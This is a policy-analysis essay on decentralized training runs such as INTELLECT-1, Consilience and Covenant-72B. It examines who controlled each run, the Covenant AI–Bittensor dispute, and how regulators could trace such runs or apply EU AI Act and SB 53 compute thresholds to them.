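The conclusion doesn't quite follow, even if all three premises are true. An operator who can change the rules could later close a run that anyone may be free to join now. Three people acting together may also be able to do what none of them can do alone.

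The operators have described their systems in enough detail to show where most of the powers lay:

| Power | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting nodes in | Prime Intellect | Nous Research, by whitelist | Nobody; open registration |
| Tracking the nodes | A master store | A program on Solana | The Bittensor blockchain |
| Carrying the updates | A private network | Mostly direct connections | Cloudflare storage |
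| Selecting the updates | Nobody; all were averaged | Nobody; witnesses recorded which had arrived | A validator |
| Choosing data and settings | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI |
| Ending the run | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI |

### Who could keep a participant out

All of INTELLECT-1's nodes communicated over one private network, which ran on the commercial service Tailscale. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that their software for exchanging updates required this. The network's administrator, presumably Prime Intellect, therefore had to admit each machine. A small shared database, the master store, tracked which machines were present. Every node sent it a signal every two seconds, and the system removed any node that sent none for six seconds. Prime Intellect designed that rule to handle crashes. It could have used its position to shut participants out, though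 nothing suggests that it did.

Psyche replaces the master store with a program on the Solana blockchain. The program holds the list of participants, moves the run from one phase to the next, and supplies the random numbers used to assign training text to participants. The blockchain's records are public, so an operator would struggle to exclude someone secretly. But Nous openly kept a whitelist, and its launch post doesn't explain who can change the program or a run's settings.

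Entry to Covenant-72B was open, but its validator could still exclude a participant from any round under the Gauntlet scoring system's rules. Clark describes Gauntlet as Covenant's own software, but Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, says he wrote the original mechanism, and he co-wrote the Gauntlet paper.

### Who could halt a run

No ordinary supplier could have stopped INTELLECT-1, because the other nodes would have carried on. This is an advantage over a single data centre, where the owner of the building can stop the whole run.

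Suppliers have somewhat more power on Psyche, because the program pauses a run when the number of nodes falls below a set minimum. Suppose five companies supply 24 nodes, four or five each, and the minimum is 16. If any two companies leave, only 14 or 15 nodes remain, and the run stays paused until enough nodes join.

The services a run relies on are a bigger weakness than the suppliers. Cloudflare stored Covenant-72B's updates and could have closed one participant's account or all of them. Lidin and colleagues also prepared the training text in advance and kept it in online storage for the nodes to fetch.

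Covenant-72B depended on Bittensor too. According to cvj.ch's *Bittensor und TAO*, a German-language introduction to the network, Bittensor's blockchain uses "proof of authority", in which a limited set of approved computers confirms the transactions. The Opentensor Foundation controls the system. Such a blockchain gives participants a public record, but much less protection against the people in charge than a blockchain that anyone can help run.

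Psyche relied less on any one service. A joining node can download the current model from Hugging Face or from other nodes, so Hugging Face could not have ended a run by deleting its copy. Nodes connect to one another directly in about 90 per cent of cases and use relay servers for the rest.

The number of suppliers therefore tells us little about how easy a run is to stop. Suppose a run can't continue without its operator, its validator and its storage company, and that each of them separately has a 5 per cent chance of withdrawing under pressure. The chance that at least one does so is

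1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent

That figure is the same for a run with 20 suppliers and a run with 2,000.

### Who decided what entered the model

Open entry makes a gatekeeper harder to avoid, because whoever filters out strangers' bad updates also decides which updates enter the model. Prime Intellect had a say over who joined INTELLECT-1, so the run could average every node's updates. Covenant-72B admitted everyone, so it had to select which updates to use. An operator can give up control over either who joins or which updates are used, but giving up both is risky.

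Selecting updates is also only a small part of deciding what a model learns. The training text matters at least as much, and the operator chose it in all three runs. Nous left some less common languages out of Consilience's training text and gave computer code about five times its natural weight. These choices are reasonable for a model of that size, and Nous published them. But they determined which languages the model would learn well, and Nous didn't describe any way for suppliers to influence them.

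Prime Intellect changed the training text while INTELLECT-1 was running. For the last fifth of the run, it raised the share of educational web pages from 55 to 80 per cent, halved the share of code to 10 per cent and dropped a collection of mathematical pages. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that the model's error was already much lower on code than on ordinary text. Covenant AI also switched to a different mixture at the end, which was about a quarter examples of instructions and answers.

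Lidin and colleagues made another change that affected every participant. For most of the run, the nodes applied the average update to the shared model in full. When progress slowed late in training, Lidin and colleagues scaled the update down to 0.65 of its size, which helped. Someone must have had the power to make this change for the whole run, but Lidin and colleagues do not describe a vote among the participants.

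Operators also controlled the stage after pre-training, which most shapes how a model answers users. Prime Intellect and Arcee AI fine-tuned INTELLECT-1 in 16 rounds on examples and 8 on preferences, then merged the best results. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned Covenant-72B "offline", outside the open run. In INTELLECT-2, central machines made every change to the model throughout the run.

The operators were making ordinary engineering decisions, not censoring anything, and there is no sign that contributors objected. But each operator could have made quite different decisions without asking anyone, so a single party did decide what entered each model.

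### The end of Consilience

In the post that closed the Consilience run, Nous Research wrote that it had shown it could train a model of this size over the internet and was now "moving from provability to performance". Its next step was a series of smaller experiments to find the best training recipe.

The post did not mention the 20 trillion tokens Nous had planned or the number it had reached. Lidin and colleagues tested a published checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and list it as trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, or 6 per cent of the plan. They call Consilience "ongoing" in their March 2026 paper, so Nous may have left open the possibility of resuming it, but Nous treated the run as a past milestone.

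The word "performance" was probably also a comment on the model. Lidin and colleagues tested several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. Consilience scored 24.2 per cent, about the same as guessing. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent with only about a fifth as much training compute. The comparison is a little unfair to Consilience, because scores usually improve near the end of a training schedule and Nous had stopped long before that. Nous had also said it wasn't trying to do well on such tests. Weak results would have been a good reason to move on, but Nous did not give them as its reason.

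Nous was entitled to stop its own project, and it needed nobody's agreement to do so. The Solana program could coordinate the nodes already in the run, but nothing in it could require Nous to keep supporting the run or to recruit more suppliers.

Anyone who disagreed could have downloaded the checkpoint and continued the training, since the software and datasets were also public. But few people could have afforded to finish it. At INTELLECT-1's efficiency, training on the remaining 18.8 trillion tokens would have taken about 3.3 million H100-hours, which would have cost about $4.9 million at the price Prime Intellect once advertised.

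### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Covenant AI's departure was a sharper test, because the operator had fallen out with the network it used. On 9 April 2026, a month after the company reported the 72-billion-parameter run, its founder, Sam Dare, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. In his statement, quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare wrote that people had joined Bittensor because of a promise that "no single entity controls it", and called that promise a lie.

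Dare mainly criticized how Bittensor changes its software. Three people, known as the triumvirate, manage the account that approves network upgrades. The account is a multisig, which means it needs signatures from more than one key-holder. Bittensor presents this as shared governance. Dare called it "decentralization theatre" and wrote that Steeves effectively controlled the other two and made changes whenever he liked.

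Dare also accused Steeves of four specific actions against Covenant AI. Steeves answered them the next day, as reported in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026):

| Dare's accusation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions, the new tokens that Covenant AI's subnets received | He had no power to do so; he sold some of his own tokens, and anyone's trades affect emissions |
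| He took away the company's power to moderate its own channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the power |
| He deprecated the company's infrastructure, or declared it obsolete | He was "not even sure" what this meant |
| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on the company | The sales came to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams |

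Steeves's account of the emissions is plausible. He said he had sold because the subnets were not running and were destroying nearly all their miners' tokens. The TAO Daily had reported the same about subnet 3 on 1 April, more than a week before the quarrel became public. But Steeves admitted overruling Dare in Dare's own channel, even if he did so to protect other people's posts, and he did not answer the most important charge, that he controlled the triumvirate.

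The TAO Daily's longer account, *The Bittensor Schism*, is much less favorable to Dare. It reports that he sold about 37,000 TAO worth of subnet tokens, or roughly $10 million, within hours of his announcement. It also quotes the owner of another subnet, known as Fish, who sided with Steeves. According to Fish, Steeves built the first version of Templar, found developers for it and gave Dare the subnet's owner key for free. If so, the operator of the best-known permissionless run got its position from the network's co-founder.

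The quarrel came after Covenant-72B had finished training, so it doesn't show that anyone could have stopped the run. But because participants earned tokens, someone might put pressure on such a run by lowering the tokens' value, without banning anybody. In the two hours after Dare's statement, the price of TAO fell from $338 to $285, which cut the value of every miner's earnings by about 15 per cent. Steeves and Dare could each influence a subnet's income by selling its tokens, which took a large holding but no special power over the software.

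### What subnet 3 trained next

Steeves had a new system running on subnet 3 by 13 April, four days after Covenant AI left. The TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* reports that he rebuilt the subnet from scratch and renamed it Teutonic. (Const is his online name.) He did this while Dare still held the owner key, so the key gave Dare no veto over what the subnet trained. Steeves warned people not to buy the subnet's token until the matter was settled, because Dare might have been able to take buyers' money.

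Teutonic is a contest to improve one model, the "king", rather than a run that combines updates from many nodes in every round. Miners train improved versions of the king on whatever machines and data they like, and validators compare each challenger with the king on the same texts. At first, the owner of the reigning king received all the subnet's rewards. A miner can do all its training in one data centre, so Teutonic is closer to a series of separate runs than to a single distributed one.

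Steeves's stated goal was a model with a trillion parameters. He told the community that Covenant AI had needed the whole life of the subnet to reach 72 billion. The blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, in BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*, gave a date of mid-to-late May 2026. What the subnet is known to have done is much smaller:

- It finished a model of 1 billion parameters and began one of 3.3 billion, according to The TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days*.
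- Steeves then announced a 24-billion-parameter model, as The TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* reports. There is no sign that the subnet finished it.
- From 2 June to 10 August it ran a 70-day contest, which produced Teutonic-I.
- The Teutonic team has since described a starting point for a 110-billion-parameter model, with random weights and no training yet.

The trillion-parameter run does not appear to have taken place. The description dendriteholdings published with its model, *Teutonic-I 10B*, gives the finished size as 8.6 billion parameters, less than 1 per cent of the goal and about an eighth of Covenant-72B. BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release of 6 October 2026, *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage*, lists training projects from Bittensor's autumn conference, and the largest model it mentions has 8 billion parameters.

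Teutonic-I may well be a better model than Covenant-72B despite its smaller size. Its developers report an average of 62.3 per cent on eleven tests, against 57.6 per cent for Covenant-72B. But nobody has reproduced these results, and the developers have not named the training data or documented whether it contained the test questions.

Teutonic comes closer than Covenant-72B to a run in which no one chooses the training text, since each miner chooses their own. But whoever sets the mixture of texts used to judge the models can steer the run without touching anyone's training. A challenger became king only if its average error on those texts was lower than the king's by more than a fixed margin, 0.0015 by default, after allowing for chance. In 2,163 duels, 203 challengers became king. The texts came from 12 datasets, and somebody adjusted the mixture as the models improved. If the mixture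 contained no Bengali, for example, a challenger could become king while getting worse at Bengali. Steeves is the first author named on the model's technical report.

### What public code and checkpoints protect

Defenders of these projects can answer that a party running a central service has a veto only if the others can't replace what it provides. If they can, it can only delay them. Prime Intellect had found that its private network slowed exchanges between continents, and was already writing software to do part of the network's job. If the participants in the earlier example could change storage companies, only the operator and the validator could still stop the run, and the chance of its stopping would fall from 14 to just under 10 per cent.

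Even the operator may be replaceable when it publishes its work. Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1's code, training data and intermediate checkpoints. Covenant AI released its checkpoints under a licence that lets others build on them, and Nous published Psyche's code. Other people build on such releases. Bittensor Subnet 47 plans to start its own pre-training from a subnet 3 checkpoint, and CortexLM's *Teutonic-1-Chat-Preview* appears, from its name and design, to be a chat model made from Teutonic-I.

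What happened after Covenant AI left only partly supports this defence. BlockEden.xyz writes that miners restarted all three of the company's subnets from public code "without a central operator", and takes this as evidence that Bittensor is decentralized. But according to the more detailed account in the TAO Daily, Steeves replaced Covenant AI's system on subnet 3 and started a new model. The subnet survived because Steeves, whom Dare had accused of having too much power, took over as its operator.

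Bittensor has since tried to make subnet owners easier to replace. Under a proposal called Conviction, owners lock up tokens for months or years and gradually lose their voting power and ownership if they stop locking them. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports that the change has gone live. It should make a sudden exit like Dare's more expensive. BlockEden.xyz points out that it may also strengthen whoever can afford to lock up the most tokens.

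The defence is also weaker evidence of decentralization than it seems. LLM360, an open-source project, trained its 65-billion-parameter K2 model in a conventional cluster and published its checkpoints, and anyone can continue from those just as they can from Covenant-72B's. Publishing a model makes it very hard to suppress, however it was trained. A distributed run adds a group of suppliers who already have the software and know how to use it, which could make it quicker to restart training if they are willing and someone pays.

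### What a real test would involve

In a real test of censorship resistance, a party with power over a run, such as the operator, a storage company or a court, would try to stop it or remove something from the training text while it was under way. Some participants would have to want to continue and manage to train the same model to its planned end. The delay and any loss of quality would show how well the run had resisted.

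An operator could run a milder test by announcing in advance that it would withdraw all its own services and staff halfway through a run, then seeing whether the participants finished. Nous, Prime Intellect and Covenant AI have not reported doing this.

No event so far meets these conditions. Nous ended Consilience itself, and no supplier is known to have wanted to continue. The Bittensor dispute came after Covenant-72B was complete. The Christmas Day attack on Templar was a different kind of test, and the subnet needed its developers to recover.

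The operators' accounts mention no attempt by a government, court or hosting company to stop any of these runs. One may have gone unreported, but an authority would have had little reason to try. The models were well behind the leading ones of their time, most of the training text was already public, and the operators had promised from the start to give the results away.

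## Traceability: what a regulator could see

An authority would have to find out who was behind one of these runs to stop it, or even to apply the law to it. Some writers on AI policy fear that decentralized training will make this impossible. The simplest version of their argument is that decentralized runs use many small, scattered machines that nobody can keep track of, so rules based on the amount of computation used in training will fail.

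The published versions are more careful. Kryś and colleagues explain that large data centres suit regulators because they are easy to find and belong to few owners. If training moves elsewhere, regulators may no longer be able to detect a run or shut it down. A peer-to-peer run, in which the nodes coordinate themselves, might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". Kryś and colleagues also warn of compute structuring, in which a developer splits a run among several cloud companies so that none sees all of it. But they expect the largest companies to keep their lead, and they think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI stays well behind and defences improve.

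According to Epoch AI, many proposals for regulating AI depend on training over the internet remaining far behind the leading models, and regulators would have to catch up quickly if it did not. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives two conditions for a compute threshold to work: advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Distributed training could undermine the first condition by letting developers train advanced models without large clusters.

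*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the leading runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. It also cites Mueller, who thinks governing AI compute is unrealistic because it is "just distributed computing", and governing it would mean controlling all such infrastructure.

These claims are about what may happen. The simple argument also describes today's decentralized runs, and we can check that description against the record.

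### The machines on record

The table gives the training compute of the main runs, calculated by the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token, except for the 2026 Pluralis run, which uses the company's own figure. For Covenant-72B, the rule gives 6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Run | Nodes at work at once | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
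| Covenant-72B | up to 20 contributing | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Consilience, at 1.2 trillion tokens | not published | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| INTELLECT-1 | up to 14 | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Pluralis, 2026 | about 105 | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP |
| Pluralis, 2025 | well under 1,600 | 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |

The machines were geographically scattered, and INTELLECT-1 alone spanned three continents. But the two largest runs with published node counts used at most a few dozen data-centre servers, many of which contributors probably rented. The run closest to the popular picture of many small machines, the Pluralis volunteer run of 2025, did about one three-hundredth as much computing as Covenant-72B. INTELLECT-2 had more than 800 nodes, but every change to its model took place on one central cluster.

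Covenant-72B's nodes needed hardware and bandwidth that are hardly ever found together outside commercial data centres. Fair Observer's claim that Covenant-72B and the 2026 Pluralis run "took place entirely outside a corporate data center" is therefore misleading about where the machines were, although it may be true that neither run took place in a single company's own data centre.

The runs were also easy to notice. INTELLECT-1 and the Pluralis runs had public dashboards, and Bittensor's blockchain recorded the validator's scores. In December 2025 Epoch AI, an outside research group, identified Covenant AI's Templar as the largest active network it had found and estimated the network's speed while the model was still training, using information a regulator could also have found online.

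### Host, payer and operator

A regulator who knows a run exists may still need to find three different parties. The host knows where the machine is and can switch it off, the payer decides whether the node stays in the run, and the operator can end the whole run.

In the 2025 Transformer article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate computing power, argue that fears about decentralized training are overstated. They say only about a dozen companies own data centres that could together supply enough computing for a leading model. Cloud companies record how heavily each client uses their machines and how much network traffic it generates. If governments had these companies share information, a developer could not easily hide a large run by dividing it among them.

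Heim and Pilz were discussing leading models trained across several large data centres. The short list of owners doesn't help much with a run of Covenant-72B's size, because many smaller companies could host 20 servers. But those companies have similar records. If an investigator already had the address of one INTELLECT-1 node, its host could have confirmed that eight GPUs had been running almost continuously and exchanging data with machines abroad.

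The cloud company's records might not show who paid for a server. Contributors to INTELLECT-1 rented their servers through Prime Intellect's platform, so the cloud company may have dealt only with Prime Intellect. An investigator would then need the cloud company's records to locate the machine and the platform's records to identify the person paying for it. A contributor known publicly only by an online handle would still have had an account with the platform, and presumably a means of payment.

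Payers are hardest to identify in Covenant-72B, where participants registered on a blockchain without giving their names. But Lidin and colleagues explain that each participant needed its own Cloudflare storage account, whose location was visible to everyone on the network. A court with authority over Cloudflare could therefore have asked that one company about every participant. Some account details might have been false or belonged to intermediaries, but the list would have been short, with at least 70 identifiers over the whole run.

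Operators were the easiest to find because they published their own names and often their staff's. They also had investors. Kryś and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 six start-ups in the field, including Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis, had raised about $145 million in venture capital.

| Party | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Up to eight data centres | Unnamed, almost certainly data centres | Homes, small hosts and cloud companies |
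| Payer | Companies and online handles, many probably with a rental account | Blockchain identifiers, each with a storage account | Contributors admitted by Pluralis' own software |
| Operator | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI | Pluralis Research |

Home computers in the Pluralis runs are harder to trace because no hosting company keeps records on them. But contributors had to connect to Pluralis's admission software, which is how Pluralis could report that requests to join came from 612 internet addresses. An investigator could start from those addresses, although each identifies a connection rather than a person.

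The operator matters most to a regulator. Covenant AI could have ended its run or changed the training text without knowing who any of the participants were, so an authority could have affected the whole run by dealing with Covenant AI alone. This would not hold for a run whose nodes truly coordinated themselves, but none of these runs worked that way.

### What hosts have to ask

Hosts can only pass on what they know, so much of what a regulator can learn from them depends on whether they check who their customers are. Banks do this under "know your customer" rules. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on such checks for cloud computing was moving too slowly to prevent compute structuring.

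In January 2026 the United States published conditions for exporting certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). The recipient must run rigorous customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The conditions were prompted by concern about Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, not about decentralized training.

A broader rule followed in November 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers need a licence to send chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. The Commerce Department treats a data centre that doesn't answer questions about its customers as potentially in violation. Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the customers are Chinese. Shipments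 to buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports them monthly. At first the rule did not cover data centres inside the United States. In an interview for Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said the rule was a large change. In the mid-2000s the department had concluded that it had no authority to license computing power provided overseas.

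Congress was also considering the Chip Security Act, which would direct the government to require location tracking for exported advanced chips (Mondaq, *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*).

These measures should lead hosts to keep better records, but they would not have flagged the runs described here. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 H100s. If one B200 server counts as two H100 servers, all 20 places in Covenant-72B come to 320 H100s, less than half the November limit, and the servers were probably spread over several hosts. That limit also applies only to Chinese companies' access, and the licences for the five named countries cover shipments of chips, not training runs. A regulator could have traced these runs if it had looked for them, but no current customer check would have alerted it to them.

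### The runs against the thresholds

The legal thresholds depend on the total computation used to train a model, not on the number or location of the machines. California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier AI, on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

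The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It also places lighter duties on providers of all general-purpose models, but sets no numerical threshold for what counts as one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

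| Threshold | Consequence | Covenant-72B's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP (EU guidelines) | Duties on documentation and copyright | 4.8 times the threshold |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | Added duties to test the model, report serious incidents and secure it | One twenty-first |
| 10²⁶ operations (SB 53) | Duties on safety planning and reporting, mostly for large companies | Less than 1/200 |

Covenant-72B is therefore a general-purpose model under the Commission's criterion, and INTELLECT-1, at 60 per cent of the threshold, is not. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, and an error of that size would not change either classification.

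The criterion has exceptions both above and below the threshold, because the Commission treats compute only as a rough guide to what a model can do. Covenant-72B would not qualify for an exception, because it scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 per cent of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. Nous could argue that Consilience wasn't capable enough to count, because its MMLU score was no better than guessing even though it used nearly three times the threshold amount of compute. But Consilience did much better on some other tests in Lidin and colleagues' comparison.

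None of the runs came near the thresholds for the most powerful models. Even if Nous had trained Consilience on all 20 trillion tokens, the run would have used less than half of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk if it has an equivalent impact, but these models were far behind the leading ones. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model released around the same time.

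The simple argument also assumes that a regulator must watch the machines to know how much compute a run has used. The European rules work differently. A provider has to estimate its own compute and notify the Commission within two weeks once it knows that the model will reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines allow two methods of calculation:

C = N · L · H · U

C ≈ 6 · P · D

The hardware method multiplies the number of GPUs (N), the time they ran (L), their peak speed (H) and the share of that speed they achieved (U). The operator of a permissionless run can't easily use this method, because it doesn't know what machines its participants have. The other method needs only the number of parameters (P) and training tokens (D), which the operator chooses. If both numbers are public, anyone can repeat the calculation, even if every participant is anonymous.

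Open participation makes it harder to know a run's total compute in advance. The AI Act assumes that developers allocate their computing resources before training starts, but Prime Intellect decided late how long to train INTELLECT-1. This uncertainty would not excuse a provider from reporting, because a provider that expects to stay below the threshold must still monitor its total during the run.

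Compute thresholds may even catch distributed runs at a somewhat lower model capability than centralized ones, because combining updates from many nodes wastes part of the computation. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a run with 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computation as a centralized run for the same result. At 10²⁵ FLOP, such a run would produce a model about as good as one from a centralized run using 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

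Tracking machines still matters, because a developer may ignore the law or understate its total. The rules would fail if regulators could not identify the developer or check what it reported, but not simply because the machines were scattered.

### Who is the provider of a jointly trained model?

The AI Act places its duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even for free. A provider can be based anywhere. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as putting it on the market, and the uploader, not the repository, is the provider.

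The European Commission's guidelines cover a case very like these runs, in which different people or organisations develop a model for a "collaborative or consortium". Under them, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it may be the collaborative or consortium itself, depending on the case. Covenant AI, the coordinator for Covenant-72B, set the design and the training text, refined the model afterwards and released it. The participants who supplied nodes did none of these things, so they are very unlikely to be providers.

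The Act covers free models only if the supplier offers them "in the course of a commercial activity". Covenant AI probably did, because it is a company and its subnet had a token that people traded, though it might argue that it wasn't engaged in business.

A run with no coordinator would be a problem for the Commission. If the provider were the collaborative itself, made up of 70 blockchain identifiers, it is unclear who would write the documents or pay a fine, and the guidelines do not cover this. No run on record has raised the problem yet, because a company or a small team published each model.

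INTELLECT-2 falls under another rule because Prime Intellect modified another company's model. The Commission normally treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Which computation counts also depends on the threshold. The basic 10²³ criterion includes only computation that contributes directly to changing the parameters. For the 10²⁵ systemic-risk threshold, providers must also include the work of generating any training data they don't publish, even data they discard. The contributors' nodes in INTELLECT-2 generated such data and did about 80 per cent of the computing, so their work would count towards the systemic-risk threshold but perhaps not towards the basic criterion.

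In Teutonic, the contest that replaced Covenant AI's run on subnet 3, miners improved the model 203 times in succession. Most of them probably added only a small part of its total compute, so few if any would become providers under the one-third rule by modifying it. The most likely provider is whoever released the finished model under their own name.

### What open-source release exempts

Covenant AI released its model under an Apache licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The AI Act exempts providers of such models from some duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify, they must publish the parameters and explain the model's architecture and use, and they can't charge for access.

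| Duty | Does an open-source provider have to meet it? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes |

Covenant-72B appears to meet the conditions. Its participants earned tokens for their work, but the Commission's examples of monetisation all involve what users must give for a model, such as money, personal data or attention to advertisements, rather than payments to suppliers. Covenant AI would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The summary would not be hard to write, since nearly all the text came from DCLM, a public collection of web pages.

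A Covenant-sized run therefore has only a few legal duties. Covenant AI released the model in 2026, after the duties for new models took effect in August 2025. According to the guidelines, the Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

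### How soon larger runs could arrive

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest decentralized runs has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Compute for the leading models has recently grown about fivefold a year. In December 2025, the largest decentralized runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the leading ones. If both trends continued, the decentralized runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

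Opinions about feasibility have also shifted. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that training a leading model across ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet was too slow and unreliable. Epoch AI's December article concludes that training over the internet at that scale is probably feasible if developers combine the known methods for reducing traffic, but that they might not be able to collect enough machines.

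Epoch AI estimates how large such a network might become by comparing it with two earlier ones. At its peak, Folding@home could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is above the EU threshold but far less than a leading model uses. Bitcoin's mining machines are worth about $30 billion, enough to build a one-gigawatt AI data centre and train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold but are unlikely to match the leading developers this decade.

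Epoch AI's estimate of Templar's effective speed, 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, looks too high. It would make Templar about 300 times slower than the largest AI data centres. Figures that Lidin and colleagues published later imply about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, based on an average of 16.9 nodes each processing 11.8 million tokens every 21 minutes. At that speed, Templar was more than 4,000 times slower than those data centres. Epoch AI's range for future growth also fits the lower speed, because Folding@home ran at about 35 times that speed.

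Catching up with the leading developers is the wrong test for the law, however, since the thresholds are fixed numbers and the leading models have already passed them. Covenant-72B needed only 21 times more compute to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The date at which a decentralized run gets there depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Growth after March 2026 | Reaches 10²⁵ FLOP | Reaches 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
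| 20-fold a year | Spring 2027 | Around the end of 2027 |
| Fivefold a year | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

The slower rate fits recent runs better. Compute grew about eightfold in the 16 months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, or nearly fivefold a year. No decentralized run reported since then appears to have matched Covenant-72B. The 20-fold average includes the early years, when the runs were tiny and could grow quickly. At fivefold a year, decentralized training would cross the legal thresholds but get no closer to the leading models.

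Money would not prevent a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold. At INTELLECT-1's efficiency and the $1.49 per H100-hour that Prime Intellect once advertised, it would cost about $11 million. Finishing it in 100 days would take about 3,100 H100s, or 0.02 per cent of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide. The argument that only a dozen companies own enough machines therefore holds for the leading models but not for models at the EU threshold. The Commission would still have no trouble finding the run's operator if it were as public as Covenant AI.

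### Runs that try to hide

All the runs discussed here are known because their operators announced them, so any model trained in secret would be missing from the list. Operators needed publicity to recruit suppliers, attract investors and, on Bittensor, interest people in a token. These runs were easy to find, but that is weak evidence of how easily a regulator could find one whose operator avoided attention.

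A secretive developer would also have good reason not to organise a community run. Every outside supplier would be a possible witness, and an open invitation would reveal the project. The developer would more likely use machines it owned or rented. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed rather than decentralized training. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B are relevant here mainly because they showed that the training methods work over the internet. A secret run would not have their dashboards, named operators and public records.

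A hidden run would still leave some of the same evidence. If it used the same methods, it would need similar hardware, which somebody would have to house and pay for. Hosts would still see heavy use and network traffic, but their records would help only if someone examined them and the customer's details were true. Transformer notes that reinforcement learning could make detection harder because it requires fewer exchanges between machines, and so less of the large-scale cabling that would reveal a project.

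*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a simulation study by Rahman, finds that dispersed training could weaken threshold rules. It recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking, whistleblowing programmes, limits on unregistered hardware, and ordinary intelligence and police work. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or lowering the size at which monitoring begins, which would make monitoring more intrusive. Internet providers could also look for suspicious traffic, but according to the paper, competent developers might evade them.

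A memory limit would work on runs like Covenant-72B, in which every node had to hold the whole model. It would work less well on runs that split the model among many machines, as Pluralis has done at a much smaller scale. Chip tracking and whistleblowing do not depend on how a developer divides the work, and unlike a dashboard, they do not require the developer's cooperation.
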